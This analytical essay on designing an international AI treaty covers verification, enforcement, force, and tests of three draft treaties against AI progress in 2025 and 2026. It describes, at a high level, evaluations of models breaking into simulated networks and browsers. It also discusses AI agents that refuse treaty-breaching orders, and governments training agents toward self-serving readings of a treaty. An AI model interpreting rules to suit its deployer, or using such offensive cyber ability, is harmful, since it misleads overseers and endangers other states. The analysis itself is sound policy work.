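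Scher lists 28 possible measures, five of which would mainly discourage or prevent violations rather than detect them. Organisations that admit to doing related work could accept resident auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has done since 1978, and could let an AI system check their code for prohibited methods without showing the code to foreign inspectors. Finding secret projects would require whistleblowers, intelligence and search warrants. Governments could also pay for information, as the US financial regulator does by giving whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The list also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

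Making the research a crime would probably deter more people than verifiers could catch. Scher informally estimates that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though this figure is speculative. The remaining danger depends a good deal on who continues the research, since a few hobbyists are much less dangerous than a secret state laboratory whose staff have legal protection.

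Automation could remove the advantage inspectors get from having few experts to watch. If AI systems did most AI research, a government could copy them instead of recruiting experts, and a secret project would have fewer employees who might report it. People would object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers, but inspectors would still have to find the computers running those systems.

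### From suspicion to a finding

Violations of some treaties have obvious victims who complain. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, observes that many treaty organisations have no mandate to monitor compliance, and argues that who detects breaches depends partly on whether the victims' interests match those of their governments. A secret training run may harm nobody until someone uses the model, so an AI treaty needs its own monitors.

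Monitoring many lawful sites produces false alarms. Suppose a sensor detects 95 percent of violations but also wrongly flags 2 percent of lawful data centres. If one data centre in 1,000 is breaking the rules, the sensor will flag about 20 lawful ones for every 1,000 it monitors, and less than 5 percent of its alarms will be correct. If a flagged site also fails a second check with the same error rates, the chance that it is breaking the rules rises to about 70 percent. A third failure raises it to 99 percent. These figures assume that the checks make unrelated errors, which is a good reason to combine very different methods, such as power readings and interviews.

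Someone then has to decide whether the evidence proves a breach. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer. If the answer does not settle the matter, the executive council can order an inspection, and the accused party must let inspectors in within 24 hours. A country can be inspected this way up to 20 times a year.

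The procedure is fast but seriously flawed, because every challenge inspection needs the agreement of the council's only two initial members, the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which no party to the chemical convention can do. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council also governs by unanimous consensus, so the accused could presumably block a finding against itself as well. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having both governments run their own verification programmes and receive all the information that the treaty's technical body collects. But each government would then reach its own verdict, and other states would have no neutral finding to rely on.

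Drafters could have a panel of technical experts establish the facts and leave the response to governments. The panel would be chosen before any dispute, include nobody from the accused or accusing state, and publish within ten days whether a site had exceeded the limit. A fixed FLOP limit would suit such a panel because the experts would mostly be checking a measurement. If they had to judge whether research "materially advanced toward" superintelligence, the losing side could more plausibly accuse them of making policy.

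### Do violators need help or punishment?

The right response depends partly on why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes argue that deliberate violations are rare. They think violations more often occur because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or skill to comply, or the required changes take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. On this view, which scholars call managerial, parties should clarify rules, help governments that fall behind and make each party's conduct visible. Its proponents consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value.

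The opposing enforcement view holds that high compliance can reflect undemanding rules. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, illustrate this view with a model of two states that agree to cut their tariffs. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. The deepest sustainable cut is about 37 percent, which requires the threat of never cooperating again. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how quickly the necessary punishment grows as a treaty demands more.

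Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can prove whether states generally keep their treaties, so they treat compliance as a working assumption. For AI, the parties could learn more from the pattern of early breaches. These would support the managerial view if most offenders had few technical officials, had misunderstood how to count FLOP or missed reporting deadlines, and complied once they received help. The enforcement view would gain support if capable states broke rules they plainly understood, hid the evidence, and cheated more as the military value of AI rose. The Soviet biological weapons programme was a breach of this kind.

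An AI treaty will probably face breaches by some states that lack the capacity to comply and by others that choose not to. A country with one large data centre may need help to set up a chip register, while a government that secretly trains a frontier model is breaching the treaty deliberately.

Managerial scholars also argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating without any penalty, because a violator that expects to be caught expects to gain less. For AI, whether this works depends on whether inspectors discover a secret training run before it finishes. Suppose a state would gain 100 units from a completed secret run and 30 from keeping the treaty, and that cheating ends the treaty. If inspectors stop 80 percent of secret runs before they finish, cheating is worth only 20 units on average, and the state complies. If they always discover the run, but only afterwards, the state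 keeps its model and the 100 units, and deterring it would take a penalty of more than 70.

### Do treaties usually work?

Some of the researchers who tested the tobacco treaty's effect on smoking later studied whether treaties in general work, and Hoffman and co-authors published the review in *PNAS* in 2022. The study's leader wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team had searched 11 databases and 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 quantitative evaluations. Poirier and Hoffman report in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm.

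The review found that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design choice that seemed likely to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. It found no such link for complaint, oversight or transparency procedures. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

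This is useful evidence for the enforcement view, but the conclusion is too strong for the data. States may include penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, so the penalties may be a sign of commitment as well as a cause of success. The review also converted every result into a Z-statistic, which reflects how clearly a study detected an effect as well as how large the effect was. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough.

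The sample is also a poor match for a treaty between the United States and China. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the bilateral arms control agreements that relied most on inspections and satellites. The finding on oversight therefore does not show that AI inspections would be useless. Some kinds of enforcement also would not suit an AI treaty. Expelling a state from a trade body takes away its access to markets, but expelling it from an AI treaty would free it from the treaty's limits.

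### Choosing a response

Parties have several ways to respond to a proven breach, and the quickest are not always the safest.

| Response | Who must agree | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of votes, funds or shared computing | The other parties | Days to months | Little effect on a state that needs none of them |
| Chip embargo | States in the chip supply chain | Months to years | Chips already delivered keep working |
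| Economic sanctions | Each state that imposes them | Months to years | They also cost the states that impose them |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Unpredictable | The United States and China both have vetoes |
| Cyber or military action | Nobody beforehand, under the MIRI draft | Hours to days | Mistakes, civilian harm and war |

A chip embargo would be the most natural penalty, because it uses the same supply chain as the register and limits what the offender can build later. But it would not stop a run already under way. A state with 100,000 H100s running at full speed could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days without importing anything. The MIRI draft therefore also lets its council require an offender to give up hardware, though the offender would have to cooperate.

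Sanctions have a mixed history. The Security Council imposed them on Iran several times over its nuclear programme, and lifted most after Iran accepted limits in 2015. It also imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country's first nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea kept building weapons. A government that believed AI would decide its survival would probably behave more like North Korea.

All these penalties work best against states that depend on others for chips, money or protection. The United States and China, whose violations would matter most, are the least dependent. Each could realistically threaten the other mainly with trade restrictions or with resuming its own forbidden training, which would increase the danger the treaty was meant to reduce. A treaty between them would therefore have to rely more on detecting a forbidden training run before it finished than on punishing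 it afterwards.

### Force as a last resort

Article XII of the MIRI draft goes further than any existing AI agreement. It lets a party take "protective actions" on credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, is breaking the draft's rules by developing superintelligence, or is about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must use no more force than necessary, publish its target and the conditions for stopping, and seize no territory. The council reviews each action, and other parties promise not to retaliate against one that meets these conditions.

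The legal basis for using force is doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Chayes and Chayes recount that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, State Department lawyers argued that even placing Soviet missiles in Cuba was not an armed attack that would justify force in self-defence. A data centre is even less like an armed attack than that deployment was. Parties to an AI treaty also cannot sign away the rights of a country that never joined it.

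The larger objection is that a government whose data centre had been bombed might strike back, whatever the treaty required, and two of the countries most likely to be targeted have nuclear weapons. The evidence for a strike could be wrong, since a cluster used for weather forecasting or code-breaking may look much like one used for AI. Force can also damage verification. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with international inspectors, who could then no longer account for its enriched uranium.

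Scher and colleagues accept that such actions are escalatory, but argue that states will defend themselves against a threat this large whether or not a treaty mentions it. They think that saying so openly should deter violators and lets the treaty set conditions on the use of force. MIRI adds that the draft is meant to prevent war by giving states alternatives, including verification, a way to settle disputes and an orderly way to withdraw.

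The reply is fairly convincing about conditions, because a state that has promised to publish its aims and stop when it achieves them is easier to restrain than one that has promised nothing. It is weaker on deterrence, because a threat to bomb a small country's data centre is believable, but few governments would expect the United States to bomb one in China. The review also comes after the attack, and is carried out by a council in which either superpower could probably block criticism of its own strike. Drafters who wanted to keep the article could require the attacker to publish its evidence and offer the target an immediate inspection before striking, unless the suspected run would finish before inspectors could arrive. The attacker would lose surprise, but an innocent state would have a way to prevent the attack.

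### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments might prevent some violations by building compliance into their own AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow orders unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. If a minister told such an agent to start a forbidden training run, it would refuse. Rivals could then rely on the agents' design and would have less need to monitor every order, a level of monitoring that governments would find very intrusive. The article also recommends treating an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so that a government could not blame its software for a breach.

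The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, but private companies build most frontier AI. Other parties would also have to verify that the agent in use was the one they had tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a similar idea and judges that developers could probably make current systems refuse to violate agreements with a few years of work, but that this might be extremely difficult with much more capable systems.

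Vague wording is also a problem because an AI agent has to interpret the treaty before it acts. Suppose the treaty forbids work that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and two governments ask their agents to make the training of a weather model 20 percent cheaper. One agent refuses because the method could also improve general models, while the other goes ahead because the improvement is small. Both readings are defensible, but thousands of copies of each agent could apply them before any diplomat noticed the difference. A government could also train its agents to prefer the reading that suited it and still claim, with some justification, that they followed the treaty.

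*Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to guide interpretation. Agents could apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which base interpretation on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. In the weather example, the treaty's purpose favours refusal, but the ordinary meaning of "materially" favours going ahead. The parties could instead write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. The second option is probably better for AI, since the body could send each ruling to every agent on the same day.

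Such a body could handle only a limited number of cases. If state agents performed ten million tasks a day and one in 100,000 raised a question about the treaty, the body would receive 100 questions a day. Vaguer wording that raised a question in one task in 1,000 would increase that to 10,000. Until the body answered, the agents would have to stop work or act on their own reading of the treaty.

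A limit of 10^24 FLOP would be much less ambiguous, but an agent would still need enough information to apply it. An agent managing one part of a training run could not tell whether the whole run exceeded the limit unless it knew how much compute the other parts used, and a government that wanted to cheat could withhold that information.

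## Testing three drafts against AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Drafters cannot know what AI will look like two years after a treaty enters into force, but they can check how different wordings would have coped with the past two years. Imagine that three short treaties entered into force on 1 January 2025:

- Draft A, a short ban on superintelligence: no party shall develop AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, or permit anyone on its territory to do so.
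- Draft B, a framework convention: each party shall take appropriate measures against serious risks from AI developed on its territory, and report on them every year. A conference meets each November and may adopt protocols, which bind only the parties that ratify them.
- Draft C, a very small detailed regime: no party shall permit a training run above 10^25 FLOP without a licence from a technical body. Applicants must describe how they will train and test the model, and the body shall refuse a licence if the run would seriously endanger other states. The body may change the number on 90 days' notice.

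A working treaty would have changed the events used in this test. Under Draft C, for example, some of the models discussed here might never have existed. The test therefore measures whether each draft covers what happened and how fast the parties could respond, not how much danger a treaty would have prevented.

### Four developments and a clock

The clock for each development starts in the month when public evidence first gave governments a good reason to act.

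- January 2025: open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, get close to the leaders. DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics and coding tests as the o1 model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.
- June 2025: reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use become major sources of progress. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that month that more reinforcement learning was the critical path to stronger models. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, could report that major gains were coming from it.
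- April 2026: AI gets much better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a model had completed its simulated attack on a company network for the first time.
- November 2026: progress speeds up at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

This test uses assumptions that are generous to every draft. One is that the United States and China belong to all three treaties. Draft A has no amendment procedure, so a new rule needs a new treaty. Governments would start talks at once and agree on a text in eight months, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention after the superpowers presented matching drafts. Ratification would then take 19 months, the shortest time for any ozone amendment. Under Draft B, a proposal needs six months' notice before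 the November conference, and ratification would again take 19 months. Draft C's technical body would decide within the month and then wait 90 days.

| Development | Draft | Does the text apply? | Who decides? | Evidence | Earliest month a new rule could bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models (January 2025) | A | No | Each party | The models themselves | April 2027 |
| | B | Yes, as a general duty | Each party | The models, yearly reports | June 2027 |
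| | C | No, the best-documented models are below 10^25 FLOP | Technical body | The models, estimates of their FLOP | April 2025 |
| Reinforcement learning and use (June 2025) | A | No | Each party | Public analysis | September 2027 |
| | B | Yes, as a general duty | Each party | Public analysis, yearly reports | June 2028 |
| | C | To large training runs, but not to use | Technical body | Licence applications | September 2025 |
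| Hacking ability (April 2026) | A | No | Each party | British tests | July 2028 |
| | B | Yes, as a general duty | Each party | British tests, yearly reports | June 2028 |
| | C | Yes, because of the models' size | Technical body | British tests, licence applications | July 2026 |
| Faster progress at Anthropic (November 2026) | A | Disputed | Each party | METR's public report | February 2029 |
| | B | Yes, as a general duty | Each party | METR's public report, yearly reports | June 2029 |
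| | C | To the training runs, but not to the research | Technical body | METR's public report, licence applications | February 2027 |

Only Draft C could have produced a new rule by December 2026. Under Draft A or Draft B, even evidence from January 2025 would not have led to a binding rule before the spring of 2027.

Draft A is faster than Draft B in three of the four cases, even though only Draft B has a standing conference, because governments under Draft B must wait for the conference's scheduled meetings. A government that read the argument about reinforcement learning in June 2025 would have missed the May deadline for that year's conference and had to wait until November 2026. If Draft B allowed special sessions, a protocol would take 25 months, two fewer than a new treaty under Draft A. The comparison also favors Draft A by assuming that talks would start within a month of a worrying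 report, which seldom happens when governments have no regular meeting.

### Open-weight models below the licence limit

Draft C is the strictest of the three on large training runs, but it would not have covered the open-weight models closest to the leading models in 2025, so their developers would not have needed a licence. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10^24.

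The risk from such models grew as they improved. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws they repaired. Criminals have also started to use open models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, links the rise partly to cheap, capable open models. The centre also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so this is not yet evidence that open models have given criminals new abilities.

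The technical body could have responded to R1 by lowering the limit to 10^24 FLOP, effective April 2025. OpenAI might then have needed a licence for gpt-oss-120B, depending on when it trained the model. But R1 was already public, and the body has no power to set conditions for publishing a model. To add a rule on publication, the parties would have to amend Draft C, which would take about as long as a new treaty.

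### What counts as a training run

Draft C does not define a training run, which may leave a loophole when one company adds reinforcement learning to another's model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to train the base model. Suppose one company publishes a base model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 7 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to make, but neither company used more than 10^25 FLOP, so each could argue that it needed no licence.

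Reinforcement learning is also harder to measure from outside, because it uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that Chinese developers get 15 to 35 percent of a chip's maximum speed in ordinary training, but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. An inspector who knew only that 10,000 chips of the type studied had been busy for 40 days could not tell whether a developer had performed 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far below Draft C's limit, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

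Most research compute goes into experiments and other work rather than the final training run. Draft C requires no license for any of this unless a single run exceeds the limit.

Like any limit on training, the draft's limit also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. Epoch AI accepts in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that when a model can solve a task at all, letting it compute for longer is often more efficient than giving it more reinforcement learning. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run AI agents with 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity. Draft C's September 2025 date is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it applies only to the training limit.

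A licence for training would still have had some value because it would have covered an important source of new abilities. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things that it could not do before, no matter how much computation it used when run.

### Granting a licence before anyone can test the model

The April result was fairly modest by later standards. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute thought the attack would take a person about 20 hours, and Anthropic's model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

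The institute then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute calls this a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026".

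The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute switched off the model's safeguards, had no security team watching the network, and gave the model a head start through a setup error. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found large gains. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

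Draft A does not apply because hacking, however dangerous, is only one skill. Draft B does apply, but a government could say that allowing independent tests counts as an appropriate measure.

Draft C almost certainly covers the models, since the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. But the technical body has to decide on a licence before training, when nobody can yet test the model's hacking skills, and it would have no clear power to intervene if later tests showed those skills to be dangerous. The draft also has a gap for further training. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the original's success rate on the company network and also completed an attack on a simulated industrial system. If the extra training counted as part of the licensed run, Anthropic would not have needed permission for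 it.

The developer also had evidence well before the public did. OpenAI disclosed in August that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for Astra. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Draft C requires applicants to describe their planned tests, but not to report the results. If applicants had to report results immediately, the technical body could have acted in August at the latest and had a new limit in force by November, before the institute published its Zero Energy results.

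Delays matter in this field because AI's hacking ability is growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the institute's estimates of how quickly models take on longer hacking tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of these tasks doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models improved faster still. At 4.7 months per doubling, the tasks would become about 1.6 times longer during Draft C's notice period and about 46 times longer between April 2026 and June 2028, when a protocol to Draft B could first bind anyone.

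### An exact trigger with an uncertain measurement

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

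Draft A might apply only in this case. Its ban on "developing" superintelligence arguably covers trying to build it as well as succeeding, and another party could argue that a company whose AI speeds up its own improvement is trying to build it. The United States could reply that, according to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Draft A gives nobody the authority to settle the dispute.

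Draft C covers Anthropic's large training runs but not the research that makes each run more productive. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. A lower limit would not affect the main cause of the acceleration, but it could still slow Anthropic down, because the company needs large runs to get the full benefit of its discoveries.

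A drafter might try to fix this with a clause that suspends licences once a company's progress has doubled in speed. The available figures show how hard it would be to apply:

- Anthropic's public report in August put AI's effect on its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less sure, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators.
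- METR's own benchmark estimate was 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.
- With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4.

The choice of models also matters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its underlying rate of progress had not changed, but that the internal models rule this out. Under such a clause, Anthropic and its critics could each defend a number on the side of the threshold that suits them. An exact trigger gives governments little certainty if the measurement behind it is this rough.

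The cause is also open to dispute. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments started in 2024, that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. On this reading, Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later. A technical body could respond to a single jump by cutting the limit once, but if AI keeps accelerating its own development, the body would have to make larger and larger cuts.

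Outsiders cannot easily settle these questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Under all three drafts, governments would have to rely largely on METR's judgement. Draft C requires applicants to describe their plans for a training run, but not how much AI is speeding up their research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, observe that most information about the technology's risks has come from the companies themselves.

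Access to this evidence would have saved more time than a shorter notice period. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days later. If Draft C's technical body had seen the same data in July, it could have had a new limit in force by mid-October 2026 instead of February 2027. Abolishing the notice period would have brought the date forward only to November.

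### Changing one assumption at a time

First, if Draft C's limit had been 10^24 FLOP from the start, it would have covered gpt-oss-120B, changing the result for open-weight models. It still would not have covered R1, because DeepSeek had finished most of that model's training before the treaty entered into force. Both companies in the reinforcement learning example would have needed licences. The results for hacking and for Anthropic stay the same, because the models involved were already above the higher limit, and Drafts A and B contain no number to change.

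The lower limit would have made hidden sites harder to find, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could still control known sites and track new chips, at a higher cost.

The technical body could argue about each new number for up to 23 months, and Draft C would still be no slower than Draft A or Draft B in any of the four cases. Permanent deadlock would be much worse, because the parties would have to amend Draft C to change the number, and its dates would become roughly those of Draft A.

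If the deadlock extended to licences, the result would depend on the default. Draft C forbids large runs without a licence, so a deadlock would stop all new training above 10^25 FLOP. If the text instead allowed a run unless the body objected within 60 days, the same deadlock would let every run go ahead, and Draft C would have almost no effect. Negotiators could easily underestimate the choice of default because it looks like a point of procedure.

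The most important membership question is whether the United States joins. If it does not, none of the three drafts would cover Anthropic or OpenAI, so none would apply to the advances in hacking or the faster progress at Anthropic. Britain could still test American models with the companies' cooperation, but it could not use the results to start a treaty procedure against the United States. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated training compute for frontier models in one large database. Without the United States, Draft C's licensing would therefore apply mostly to Chinese developers.

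If China stayed out instead, the results for hacking and for Anthropic would not change, because the models and the company are American. The result for open-weight models would be worse, because a lower limit would no longer apply to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The other parties could try to restrict those developers' supply of chips, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers have already moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The American government would also have a strong reason to leave Draft C, because American companies would need licences while their Chinese competitors would not.
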